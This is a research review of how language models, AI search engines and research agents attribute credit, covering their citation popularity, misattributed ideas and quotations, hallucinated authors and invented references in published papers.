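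The effect can be much larger when nothing else distinguishes the options. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One brand was real and nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But they recommended an invented brand half the time when its rating was higher by an estimated 0.075 stars. This experiment also had no live search, so it concerns only the final choice.

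A known name therefore matters mostly when sources are otherwise similar. The two protein papers may be such a case, since they report the same structure and their abstracts may be nearly interchangeable. If models choose between papers as they choose between face creams, even a weak preference for the familiar name could give the professor almost all the credit.

Recognition can also hurt a company. In a similar experiment by Chen and Koudas, the cable company Spectrum reached ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often when the model could see its name. The questions were about fibre internet, and the model apparently associated Spectrum with cable.

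### Are the cited websites more popular?

Ordinary search results are a natural baseline for AI search because many users would otherwise have seen them. The studies below compare the popularity of the websites that each links to. They use general questions, not requests for research papers, and cover only the links shown to the user.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with Gemini and with AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its results, on 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google with five AI systems on 4,706 queries. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran more than 11,000 queries from up to 243 countries.

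| Study | Measure | Ordinary results | AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Sources among the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | AI Overviews 36.5%, Gemini 27.9% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Same, first source only | 52.7% | AI Overviews 40.0%, Gemini 32.6% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Sources among the million most popular sites | 89% | 81% to 86% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Median popularity rank of those sources | 2,352 | Perplexity 5,647, GPT-4o with optional search 1,124 |
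| Aral and colleagues | Sites outside the top million | 21.2% | AI Overviews 23.3% |

Most of these figures show AI search citing less popular sites. The exception in the table is GPT-4o when it could decide whether to search. It cited fewer than one page per query on average, and its median leaves out the 19 percent of its sources that were not among the top million sites. Including them would make its typical source look less popular.

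Aral and colleagues nevertheless report the opposite, that AI Overviews linked significantly more often to the top 1,000 sites and less often to the rest. This fits poorly with their own figure in the table, possibly because their main result averages the shares from each search, while the figure in the table may pool all the sites. A few long answers with many obscure links would count for more in a pooled figure. They also used a different popularity ranking from the other two studies, which may explain the disagreement better than any difference in Google's results.

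On balance, AI search shows little sign of crediting popular websites more than ordinary search does, and Gemini seems to credit them clearly less. For AI Overviews, the difference is small when all sources are counted, and its direction is disputed.

Popularity and concentration are separate questions here too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI engines with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. All six AI engines scored lower than Google and Bing, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The AI engines also cited fewer pages per answer (4.3 on average, compared with 10.3). This could explain part of the gap,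 because many sites appear only once in a small sample, which makes the distribution look more even.

AI search can concentrate citations on a few sites even when it is less concentrated than ordinary search. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that AI platforms repeatedly cited a small set of websites. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the ten most cited sites received about 16 percent of all citations, led by Wikipedia (3.6 percent) and PubMed Central (3.3 percent), a free archive of medical papers. PubMed Central holds millions of papers by different people, so its high share doesn't show whether the credit goes to a few famous authors or to thousands of obscure ones.

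### News outlets, owners and blocked crawlers

Some differences between AI search and ordinary search have little to do with fame. In the comparison by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, ChatGPT cited the news agencies Reuters and AP more often than Google and Bing did, and cited outlets such as CNN and *USA Today* less often. All four are famous. Other outlets often reprint agency reports, so by citing the agencies, ChatGPT may sometimes credit whoever did the original reporting.

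Some AI search tools also favour their own company's websites. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, the Chinese assistant Wenxin gave 24.4 percent of its citations to websites owned by its parent company, Baidu, about 14 times the share those sites received on other platforms. Doubao favoured sites owned by its parent, ByteDance, to a similar degree. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than Google's ordinary results did.

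Publishers can also keep themselves out of Gemini's citations by blocking the crawler that Google uses to collect material for it. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in both Google's results and AI Overviews, and all 21 block this crawler. They include the *New York Times*, the BBC, *Nature*, Wiley and Elsevier's journal site, ScienceDirect. Even a famous and relevant paper in *Nature* could therefore get no link to the journal's site. Blocking does not fully explain why Gemini cites less popular sites, because the difference remained when Grossman and colleagues accounted for it.

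Less popular sources aren't necessarily more scholarly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared AI Overviews with ordinary search results on medical questions. The AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often, and academic health systems and government health services less often. A shift away from popular websites may move credit to other companies rather than to overlooked researchers.

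### How much of the literature research agents find

A research agent is a model that searches repeatedly and writes a report. If it finds only part of the literature, the authors it misses get no credit, however fairly it treats the papers it finds.

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents the topics of 72 published surveys about language models and checked how many of the 3,815 papers in the surveys' own classifications the agents found. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9 percent, and the worst found 3.2 percent. A later test with newer agents reached 25.1 percent, mainly because those agents listed more papers.

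The average survey had 53 papers to find, and o3 found about 11 of them. About 29 percent of the papers it listed were correct, so it must have listed roughly 11/0.29, or 38. A list that long could have covered more than two thirds of the expected papers, so short lists are not the main reason o3 missed most of them.

Human reference lists are an imperfect standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found that people were 2.5 times as likely as the best automated rankings to cite themselves or a direct co-author, and an agent that misses such a paper has not necessarily failed. But these references made up only about 5 percent of the human lists, too few to explain why agents miss four papers in five. A model used in that study judged only 51 percent of the papers in the human lists relevant. If the same share of the surveys' papers were relevant, and all the ones o3 found were among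 them, o3 would still have found only 41 percent of the relevant papers (0.209/0.51). The true figure is likely to be lower, because the papers in a survey's classification are probably more relevant than those in an ordinary reference list.

Agents that find few of the relevant papers could be missing well-known and obscure ones equally often, so a low rate of discovery doesn't show that they favour famous work. A direct test would compare the citation counts of the papers an agent finds with those of the papers it misses, within the same topic and year. *TaxoBench* has suitable data, since it records which papers the experts thought worth including.

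Highly cited papers probably have some advantage, because an agent that follows references is more likely to find them. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found that keyword search recovered less than 20 percent of the human references, but that following the references in the papers it found raised this to more than 80 percent, in a pool of up to 10,000 candidates. If an agent checks the reference lists of five papers chosen at random from a field, it has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding a work that half the field cites, but only about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of finding one that 2 percent of the field cites.

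This is the copying process from the theory of citation, carried out by software instead of an author. This copying affects which papers enter the pool. The software then ranks the pool by how well each text fits the topic, so an obscure paper can still come first if the search found it. The best ranking in that study placed 52 percent of the human references in its first 1,000 papers but fewer than 10 percent in its first 20, so most users would never see most of them.

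### Forgotten papers

Search can also bring credit to work that specialists have overlooked. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks these problems, had listed all ten as open, but he explained that this meant only that he did not know of a solution. One had been solved some twenty years earlier.

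These cases show that a model can find an obscure paper when the question is precise enough. Very few papers solve a given Erdős problem, so no famous paper would serve equally well. A student who wants any good source on a protein gives the model much more room to choose a familiar one. The successes also don't show how often such searches fail, because people tend to report the searches that find a solution.

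A test with a fixed list of old papers gives a rough idea of how often research agents miss relevant work. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven agents to find measurements of how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. The target was 19 papers, some from the 1980s, collected in a 2006 review. Claude Opus 4.8 found 54 percent of them on average, and between 37 and 74 percent in individual runs. GPT-5.5 found 39 percent, and Edison, an agent built for literature search, found 30 percent.

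Paywalls may be part of the problem. Of the real papers the agents cited, 63 percent were free to read, as were 91 percent of those Edison cited. If agents pass over papers they can't open, an old paper's chance of being rediscovered may depend as much on its publisher as on its fame. Searching the web did not always prevent invented references. Five of the agents produced none, but 45 percent of the distinct papers cited by Qwen3.7-Plus and 29 percent of those cited by GLM-5.2 did not exist.

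## Who is credited with an idea or a quotation

People also ask chatbots whose idea something was, or who said a famous line. A search may not settle this, because the page that explains an idea best is often not by the person who thought of it. The studies below mostly test recall.

### Originator, populariser and source

The question "Where does this come from?" can have three true answers: the originator, who had the idea first; the populariser, who made it widely known; and the source the speaker actually relied on.

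The image of seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants was about five centuries old when Isaac Newton used it in a letter to Robert Hooke, and a medieval writer had already credited it to the scholar Bernard of Chartres. Most people think of the line as Newton's. Someone who read it in a physics textbook could truthfully name Bernard as the originator (as far as anyone knows), Newton as the populariser and the textbook as the source.

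Which name matters most depends on what the credit is for. Merton argued that citations help readers check claims and find related work, and also reward the people who made the contributions. Citing the textbook can help readers in this way, but it doesn't reward Bernard.

An independent discovery, like those in the protein races, has more than one originator.

People usually credit Merton alone with the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to get the credit for joint work. His paper on it appeared under only his name, although the interviews he drew on came from the doctoral dissertation of Harriet Zuckerman, who was less well known. In 1973 Merton wrote that he had used her material so heavily that "clearly, the paper should have appeared under joint authorship."

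Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, notes that Merton acknowledged Zuckerman's dissertation in numerous footnotes to his paper. But a footnote gives much less credit than a place on the title page. Rossiter also argues that the second half of the Bible verse, about those who lose even what they have, applies widely to women in science.

The origin of the name "Matthew effect" is itself disputed. Merton's colleague David Sills pointed out that the words it is based on appeared first in Mark's Gospel, that Matthew almost certainly didn't write the Gospel named after him, and that the words belong to Jesus. A theologian later added that Jesus was probably repeating a common saying. When an astronomer suggested "the Jesus effect", Merton replied that choosing Matthew had at least reduced the Matthew effect of the term.

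A model could give a good answer in one sentence: "Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968, drawing largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews, and later said that she should have been a co-author." The answer "Robert Merton" is correct about who named the effect and whose byline is on the paper, but it leaves out Zuckerman.

### Laws with the wrong name

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law of eponymy, which is itself an example because he credited the idea to Merton.

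The claim is an exaggeration, but many cases fit it. Georges Lemaître derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble did. In 1881, Simon Newcomb stated Benford's law about the first digits of numbers, which Frank Benford rediscovered in 1938.

Names like Benford's law probably affect what a model recalls. Every document that mentions the law links it to Benford, while only those that go into its history mention Newcomb. A model could therefore credit the wrong person without any preference for fame. Such a preference would have favored Newcomb, who was one of the best-known American astronomers of his time.

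An originator can also lose credit when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. For example, few people who use the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" know that Merton coined it.

Merton thought many of these omissions harmless because knowledgeable colleagues can see where the idea came from. A student who asks a chatbot usually can't, so the same omission may hide the source from the student completely.

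### Disputed inventions

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing directly how models credit ideas. They asked eleven models, in twelve languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries to which people from different countries have documented claims. Another model then recorded the claimants named in each of the 75,896 answers.

About 60 percent of answers presented the credit as contested, and another 35 percent named a main claimant but mentioned a rival or the disagreement. Only 4.6 percent gave a single name as settled fact.

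When the question was "Who invented X?", 11.2 percent of answers gave one name as settled fact, compared with 3.1 percent when the question named two claimants, as in "Who invented X, A or B?" More than four fifths of the questions named two claimants, so an ordinary user would probably see more one-name answers than appeared in this test.

The rate also varied a lot between inventions. It was 23.6 percent for insulin, where Frank Banting is much better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, and 16.2 percent for the liquid-fuel rocket, where Robert Goddard's rivals include Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Hermann Oberth. It was 0.8 percent for radio and zero for calculus. The questions explain part of the difference, since a third of those about insulin were open, compared with one in fifteen of those about radio. But calculus had the same mix of questions as insulin, so its rate must have another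 explanation. The quarrel between Newton and Leibniz is famous, and a model that has learned about calculus has probably learned about the quarrel too.

The language of the question also affected who received credit. The table shows how often the answers named each claimant.

| Claimant | Asked in the language associated with the claim | Asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
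| Bi Sheng (printing) | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | 89% (Italian) | 83% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | 99% (English) | 98% |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | 100% (English) | 100% |

The models named the most famous claimants in every language, but whether they named less famous ones depended more on the user asking in the right language. The models clearly had Popov's name in their weights, but they gave it only about half the time when asked in another language. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language did not explain the difference.

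These results don't show that models credit the wrong person, because most of the disputes have no agreed originator. Printing with movable type has a clearer order of events, since Bi Sheng worked about four centuries before Gutenberg. About a fifth of the answers in languages other than Chinese left Bi Sheng out, even though six in seven printing questions named two claimants. The study also has no human answers for comparison. Many people would simply answer "Gutenberg", so the models may well spread credit more widely than people do.

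### Who wrote this paper?

Questions about who wrote a paper have a definite answer. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. They measured the error for each paper as

error = (wrong names + missing names) / (right names + wrong names + missing names)

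If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus someone who isn't an author, one name is wrong and one is missing, so the error is 2/4, or 50 percent.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 98 percent in all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was about 36 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Claude. After adjusting for field, year, title length and number of authors, Zhong and colleagues found that each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about 35 percent. A paper with 80 citations is three doublings above one with 10, so its odds of an error are about 27 percent as high (0.65³).

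This affects a large part of the literature. Of the 1.92 million papers from which the researchers drew their sample, 37 percent had at most two citations. But the prompt required a list of names, with no option to decline. A chatbot with that option would presumably invent fewer authors.

These error rates don't show who the models credited instead, so they can't establish whether the credit went to someone more famous. In many laboratory sciences, the head of the group is listed last and is often the best-known author. The models recalled last authors no better than their position in the list would suggest, which is weak evidence against the idea that models remember mainly the famous co-author. It is weak because the researchers did not measure the fame of individual authors.

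GPT-4o did much better when it only had to recognise the authors. Given the true list and three lists of other people from the same field, it chose correctly 79 percent of the time for papers with at most two citations, after correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mostly from failing to retrieve names they have learned. Some of the 79 percent may reflect general knowledge of who works on what. The score fell but stayed well above chance when the wrong options used a real collaborator of the first author.

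### Famous lines and fame-matched authors

People tend to misattribute quotations to famous people, and models have learned some of these mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat common human falsehoods, includes a group of questions about misquotations. In an example from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a model credited "I cannot tell a lie" to George Washington. The expected answer was Mason Locke Weems, the biographer who made up the line and attributed it to Washington. In *Truth Forest* (2023), LLaMA 2-Chat credited "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" to Mark Twain, though people usually credit it to Freud, also without good evidence.

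This evidence comes from old models and only 16 questions about misquotations. The Washington mistake repeats one that people make. The Twain answer is more interesting because the model seems to have moved the line to a different famous person, one who is often wrongly credited with quotations.

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, provide a much larger test, AttriBench. They started with a collection of 500,000 quotations and measured each author's fame by the number of Google results for their name. In that collection, White men typically had about three times as many results as Black women, so the researchers formed groups of four authors with similar fame: a White man, a White woman, a Black man and a Black woman. They took the same number of quotations from each person in a group, which gave 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors. A second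 dataset matched White, Black, Asian and Latino authors in the same way.

Eleven models had to name the author of each quotation from memory. The best, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the correct author for about 25 to 27 percent of the quotations in the first dataset and 21 to 23 percent in the second. Most of the others were right less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about 10 percentage points more accurate on quotations by White men than on quotations by any of the other three groups.

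This gap shows that the models treat groups of authors differently even when their fame is roughly equal. Because the comparison matches authors on fame, it can't show whether the models favour famous ones.

An appendix to the study reports that every model's accuracy rose with the author's fame, measured by the number of Google results. The relationship was strongest in the most accurate models, probably because the weaker models identify hardly anyone correctly, famous or not. This correlation is about whether models name the right person, and it doesn't show that they credit famous people with things they never said.

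### Authors left unnamed

Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written, without asking for the author. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47 percent of the quotations by White men and 64 percent of those by Black women.

The researchers call this suppression. Strictly, suppression means leaving out a relevant name that the model can identify, but these figures also include authors that GPT-5.1 couldn't identify. The next table compares GPT-5.1's answers to the two questions, averaged over the four groups.

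| Question | Named the right author | Named someone else | Named nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the author? | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| What was the context? | 13% | 29% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 could identify the author of only about a quarter of the quotations, so naming nobody was often appropriate. It could identify more of the White men, which could explain much of the gap between the groups. But it also gave half as many correct answers when the question was about context, so it probably left out many authors it could have named.

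In a second version of the test, the prompt included the correct author's name, along with four similar quotations and their authors. This mostly rules out ignorance as an explanation for the models' failures to name the right author. The table shows how often the models named nobody when relying on memory, and how often they failed to name the right author when the prompt contained the name.

| Model | From memory: White men | From memory: Black women | Name supplied: White men | Name supplied: Black women |
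|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 63.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4% | 68.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1% | 42.1% | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 81.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% |

When the models are given the name, the gap between White men and Black women nearly disappears for GPT-5.1 and Claude but remains about ten points for the other two. GPT-5.1 still left out or misnamed 12.1 percent of Asian authors and 4.2 percent of White authors on the dataset that compares races.

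The instructions also encouraged omissions by limiting each answer to one sentence. When the researchers supplied the name and added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the question, all the models were almost always right. A developer could therefore greatly reduce suppression by adding a few words to the prompt. The same instruction could do harm if the prompt doesn't include the name, since GPT-5.1 was wrong about 70 percent of the time when it named anyone in its summaries from memory.

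### Does the credit move to a more famous name?

People do give extra credit to those who are already famous, a pattern called the Matthew effect. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote two papers together and took turns as first author. The one led by Lewontin, who was already well known in the field, received about 525 citations, and the other received about 310. They attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, but it may also have mattered that one paper described a method and the other its results.

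S. K. Roy, a student, had done important experiments on rice, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95 percent of the credit for them. But Roy had no doctorate, so Haldane expected people to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it".

There is very little direct evidence that language models concentrate credit on famous sources. Most of the disputed inventions have no agreed originator, and the tests with papers and quotations show that models often fail to name obscure authors, but not who gets the credit instead. In a single case, GPT-4.1 named the famous co-author of the Switch Transformer paper and left out the other two.

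AttriBench could provide a better test. GPT-5.1 named the wrong person for about 60 percent of nearly 8,000 quotations, but Berman and colleagues don't report how famous the wrongly named people were. Other researchers could compare the Google results for each wrong name with those for the true author.

However, they would need a suitable baseline. A model that hasn't learned an author's name can only guess from the names it has learned, and those are mostly famous. Its wrong guesses would look more famous than the true authors even if it picked among those names at random. The wrong guesses people make about the same quotations would be a better baseline.

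For ideas, researchers could collect cases in which documents establish both who had the idea first and a more famous person who later popularised it. Newcomb and Benford are a similar case, except that Newcomb, the originator, was the more famous of the two. Researchers could then ask a model who had the idea first, who made it known, and where it comes from. If the model names the originator only in reply to the first question, it has learned the history but leaves it out of ordinary answers. If it names the populariser every time, it either hasn't learned the history or can't retrieve it.

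### What honest attribution requires

A model should not present a plausible source as the one it relied on. When it writes a claim from memory and then adds a reference, the reference may support the claim, but the model has no record of having taken the claim from it. The model can cite a paper as making the same argument, but should not present the paper as where it got the argument. The risk is obvious when the reference is invented and carries a real scholar's name, but a genuine reference can also mislead readers about where the claim came from.

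A model should also say when it is unsure who came first. "Often attributed to Plato" is a better answer than "Plato" if the model can't connect the line with any of his works. If an invention is disputed, the model can name two claimants instead of one in only a few more words.

A model that knows who originated an idea should say so when the user asks where the idea comes from, or when its answer relies on that person's distinctive argument. It doesn't need to credit the originator of a standard method each time it uses one, such as naming Newton whenever it differentiates a function.

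One objection is that a model often can't trace its ideas to their sources, because its weights have no labels showing which documents led to a particular sentence. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that misattribution is therefore intrinsic to how models generate text, whatever the user intends. People have a milder form of the same problem. The US Office of Research Integrity warns that even very ethical authors can mistake an idea they once read for their own, which it calls unconscious plagiarism.

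Some claims also have no single source. Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024), in *CiteME*, had experts examine sentences from four collections used to test citation tools. On average, only 21 percent of the sentences left the cited paper unnamed but gave enough information to identify it as the single source of a specific claim. The researchers then picked sentences with a clear answer and removed those that GPT-4o could solve from memory. Other experts found the right paper for 69.7 percent of the remaining sentences, with at most two minutes for each. A system built on GPT-4o with a search tool did so for 35.3 percent, though newer models would probably do better.

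*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) argues that models should point users to the training data that supports what they write. Even if developers managed this, a passage that supports a sentence may not be the one that produced it, which is a strong objection to demanding full provenance. The paper also warns that people might trust such citations without checking them.

It is a much weaker objection to the requirements above. A model that can't identify its source can still avoid claiming that it can. It can usually name the source when it has used a document in the prompt or a page it has just opened.

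A model's internal activity may also indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined this activity in two open models just before the models named a paper's authors. They could use it to predict about 60 percent of the variation in the papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13 percent from the titles alone. The models made errors most often on papers with low predicted citation counts. Developers could perhaps use this signal to make a model express doubt or run a search, although nobody has shown that this works in the large commercial models.

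A model that follows all three rules could still concentrate credit, because it can name a larger share of famous originators than obscure ones. Suppose it names 60 percent of the famous ones and 10 percent of the obscure ones, and answers "I don't know" for the rest. A famous originator is then six times as likely to get credit as an obscure one. Looking up the answer first could narrow that gap where the record is clear. In AttriBench, the models named the right author almost every time when the prompt included the name and asked for it.

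## What has happened to citations in published papers

Language models favour highly cited work when they write references from memory. But authors can check, replace or ignore these references before they publish, so testing the models isn't enough to show whether published papers now give more credit to famous sources.

Two large studies of real papers seem to disagree, though both may well be right. One found that authors who use language models cite slightly newer and less cited work. The other found that the references models invent tend to credit prominent people. Four researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups.

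### What readers opened after Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which added a chatbot running on GPT-4 to its search engine. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the launch to study how AI search affects what scholars read. The study had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, an archive of preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). Each record included the site that sent the reader there.

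Reading habits change over time for many reasons, so the researchers used readers who came from Google as a comparison:

effect = (Bing after − Bing before) − (Google after − Google before)

The median age of the papers people opened fell by an estimated 0.18 years among readers from Bing, relative to readers from Google. For example, a fall of 0.30 years among Bing readers and 0.12 years among Google readers would give this estimate. Bing readers also opened books 26.3 percent more often than expected from the comparison with Google readers, and they opened papers with fewer citations.

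This result is about what people opened during live search, not what they later cited. The Bing group also includes people who used only Bing's ordinary results, not the chatbot, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was.

The effect could also look larger than it is because the launch attracted new users to Bing. People eager to try a chatbot in early 2023 may have been eager to read the latest papers on AI too, and their arrival would have made the average paper opened from Bing newer even if nobody's habits had changed.

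### What authors cited after adopting a model

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at reference lists. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and used the differences in wording to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. An author counted as an adopter from their first flagged paper onwards. The researchers then compared changes in adopters' references with changes in the references of authors who had no flagged papers. The data covered January 2018 to June 2024 and included 101.6 million citations from arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (for the social sciences, law and humanities).

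| | Readers from Bing, after Bing Chat | Authors, after adopting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Opened 26.3% more often | 11.9% more likely to cite them |
| Age of the work | 0.18 years newer | 0.379 years newer |
| Citations to the work | Fewer | 2.34% lower citation impact |

The 2.34 percent drop in impact is small, and the age of the references could explain it. Impact here is the average logarithm of the cited works' citation counts, and the article mentions no adjustment for age. If a work has collected citations at a steady rate for six years, one that is 0.379 years younger would have about 6 percent fewer (0.379/6), which is more than the reported drop. Adopters may therefore have been citing work that was as prominent for its age as before, or slightly more so. Still, there is no sign that the typical adopter in this period turned to old, famous papers.

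The method detects whether authors had help with writing, not whether they had help finding sources. It counts an author who used ChatGPT only to polish an abstract as an adopter, but not one who asked it for references and wrote the abstract alone. The two uses often go together, though. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks, such as searching for information.

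Authors also chose whether to use a model. Zheng and colleagues found that biomedical authors whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing had already worked in more fields before 2023, and that the gap widened afterwards. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors with their own earlier work, which controls for fixed differences like this but not for differences that would have kept growing without chatbots.

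### When did an author adopt a model?

Dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper can also make output appear to rise after "adoption" when nothing has happened. Suppose a detector is useless and flags one abstract in ten at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 10 percent chance of a flag that month, while an author who posts five has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵). The first flag therefore tends to fall in a busy month, and the months before it tend to be quiet because, by definition, they have no flags.

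Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed this in a simulation. They also repeated the original analysis of how much adopters publish three times, each with a change that should have removed any effect: flagging papers at random, flagging papers that contained neutral keywords, and using only data from before ChatGPT. Each time, output rose after the supposed adoption, much as in the original study.

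Their criticism is about how many papers adopters write, not what they cite. The citation estimates use the same dates, but bias is less obvious there because a busy month has no clear connection with newer references. Bias could still arise if authors tend to change their vocabulary and reading at the same time, for instance when they move to a new topic. Running the same three checks on the age and citation counts of the references would show whether this matters.

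### Citing more fields is not the same as citing less famous work

Researchers have also studied whether authors who use models draw on a wider range of subjects. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics papers. Papers probably written with a model's help had longer reference lists than other recent papers, and their references covered more varied topics. Zheng and colleagues found that in 2025, 37.4 percent of references went to work outside the citing paper's field, about 6 percent more than the trend before 2023 predicted.

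Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, estimated how much of each paper's text resembled a model's writing in about two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. They compared this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) of each paper's references, which measured concentration across 26 fields, not across individual cited papers. Papers with more AI-like text had less concentrated references in every year, but the association weakened from −0.561 in 2021 to −0.207 in 2024.

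ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the early association must have come mostly from something else, perhaps the writing style of authors who work across several fields. Once many ordinary authors started using chatbots, their papers also scored high. That alone could have weakened the association, even if chatbots had no effect on what anyone cited.

None of these measures accounts for fame. An author who cited only the most famous paper in each of the 26 fields would have the lowest possible HHI on this scale, 1/26 or about 0.04, even though every citation went to a famous paper.

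### Counting references that don't exist

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2020 and August 2025. They searched two large databases for the titles of 111 million references, used a model to remove references to non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

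Some references have no match even though a model didn't invent them, because the work is in no database or an author mistyped the title. The researchers therefore used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 references had no match before 2023, and that 89 have none in 2025. The estimated rate of invented references is then 39 in 10,000, or 0.39 percent, although nobody can tell which of the 89 were invented.

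| Archive | Invented references, August 2025 | Number that month | Earlier publications of the citing papers' last authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62.1% fewer than in similar papers |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 62.6% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73.2% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27.4% fewer |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The count includes only references whose titles have no match, so it leaves out real titles listed with the wrong authors.

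Zhao and colleagues tested whether a few papers with mostly invented references were responsible. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most invented references therefore appear in lists that are otherwise real. Authors probably took a batch of suggestions from a model and didn't check them all.

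Journals catch few of these errors. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

### Who gets the credit for an invented paper?

An invented paper can be credited to a real person. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked suspicious references in computing education research by hand. One reference credited a nonexistent study of novice programmers' mistakes to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, a real researcher in the field who also helped with the checking. Another gave a real title but replaced its three authors with three other people, one with a name that looked like a garbled version of a well-known scholar's. At the field's main conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

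Zhao and colleagues used the references in arXiv papers to measure, on a much larger scale, who benefits. They couldn't tell which unmatched references were invented, so they gave each one a probability p of being invented and a probability q = 1 − p of being an ordinary failure to match. In the example above, p is 39/89, or 0.44.

The calculation then works roughly as follows. Suppose that before 2023, unmatched references credited people with 50 publications on average, and that in 2025 they credit people with 65. If the ordinary failures haven't changed, they still average 50, and the invented ones must average

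(65 − 0.56 × 50) / 0.44 = 84

publications. The whole estimate depends on that assumption about ordinary failures, which nobody can check directly.

Many invented references name authors who don't exist. The names in invented references were 22.2 percent less likely to match an existing researcher than the names in real references from the same month and field. When a name did match, that researcher had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than the researchers credited in real references, and was 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a man's name.

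The matching procedure may have inflated these figures. To avoid mixing up people who share a name, the researchers accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the person's earlier work. Someone with 200 papers on many subjects could pass this test more easily than someone with three. That advantage would matter less for real references, because the cited paper is itself part of its author's record.

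The invented references listed fewer authors than real ones. Many sciences put the head of the laboratory last, but the last author was less often the more established one in the invented references than in real ones. Models seem to have learned which names belong to a subject better than how a real team is organised.

### The real references in the same papers

Invented references can't shift much credit by themselves. They make up 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, so even if every one named a real person with 58.3 percent more citations than usual, they would raise the average by only about 0.2 percent (0.0039 × 58.3). They also don't add a citation to any real paper.

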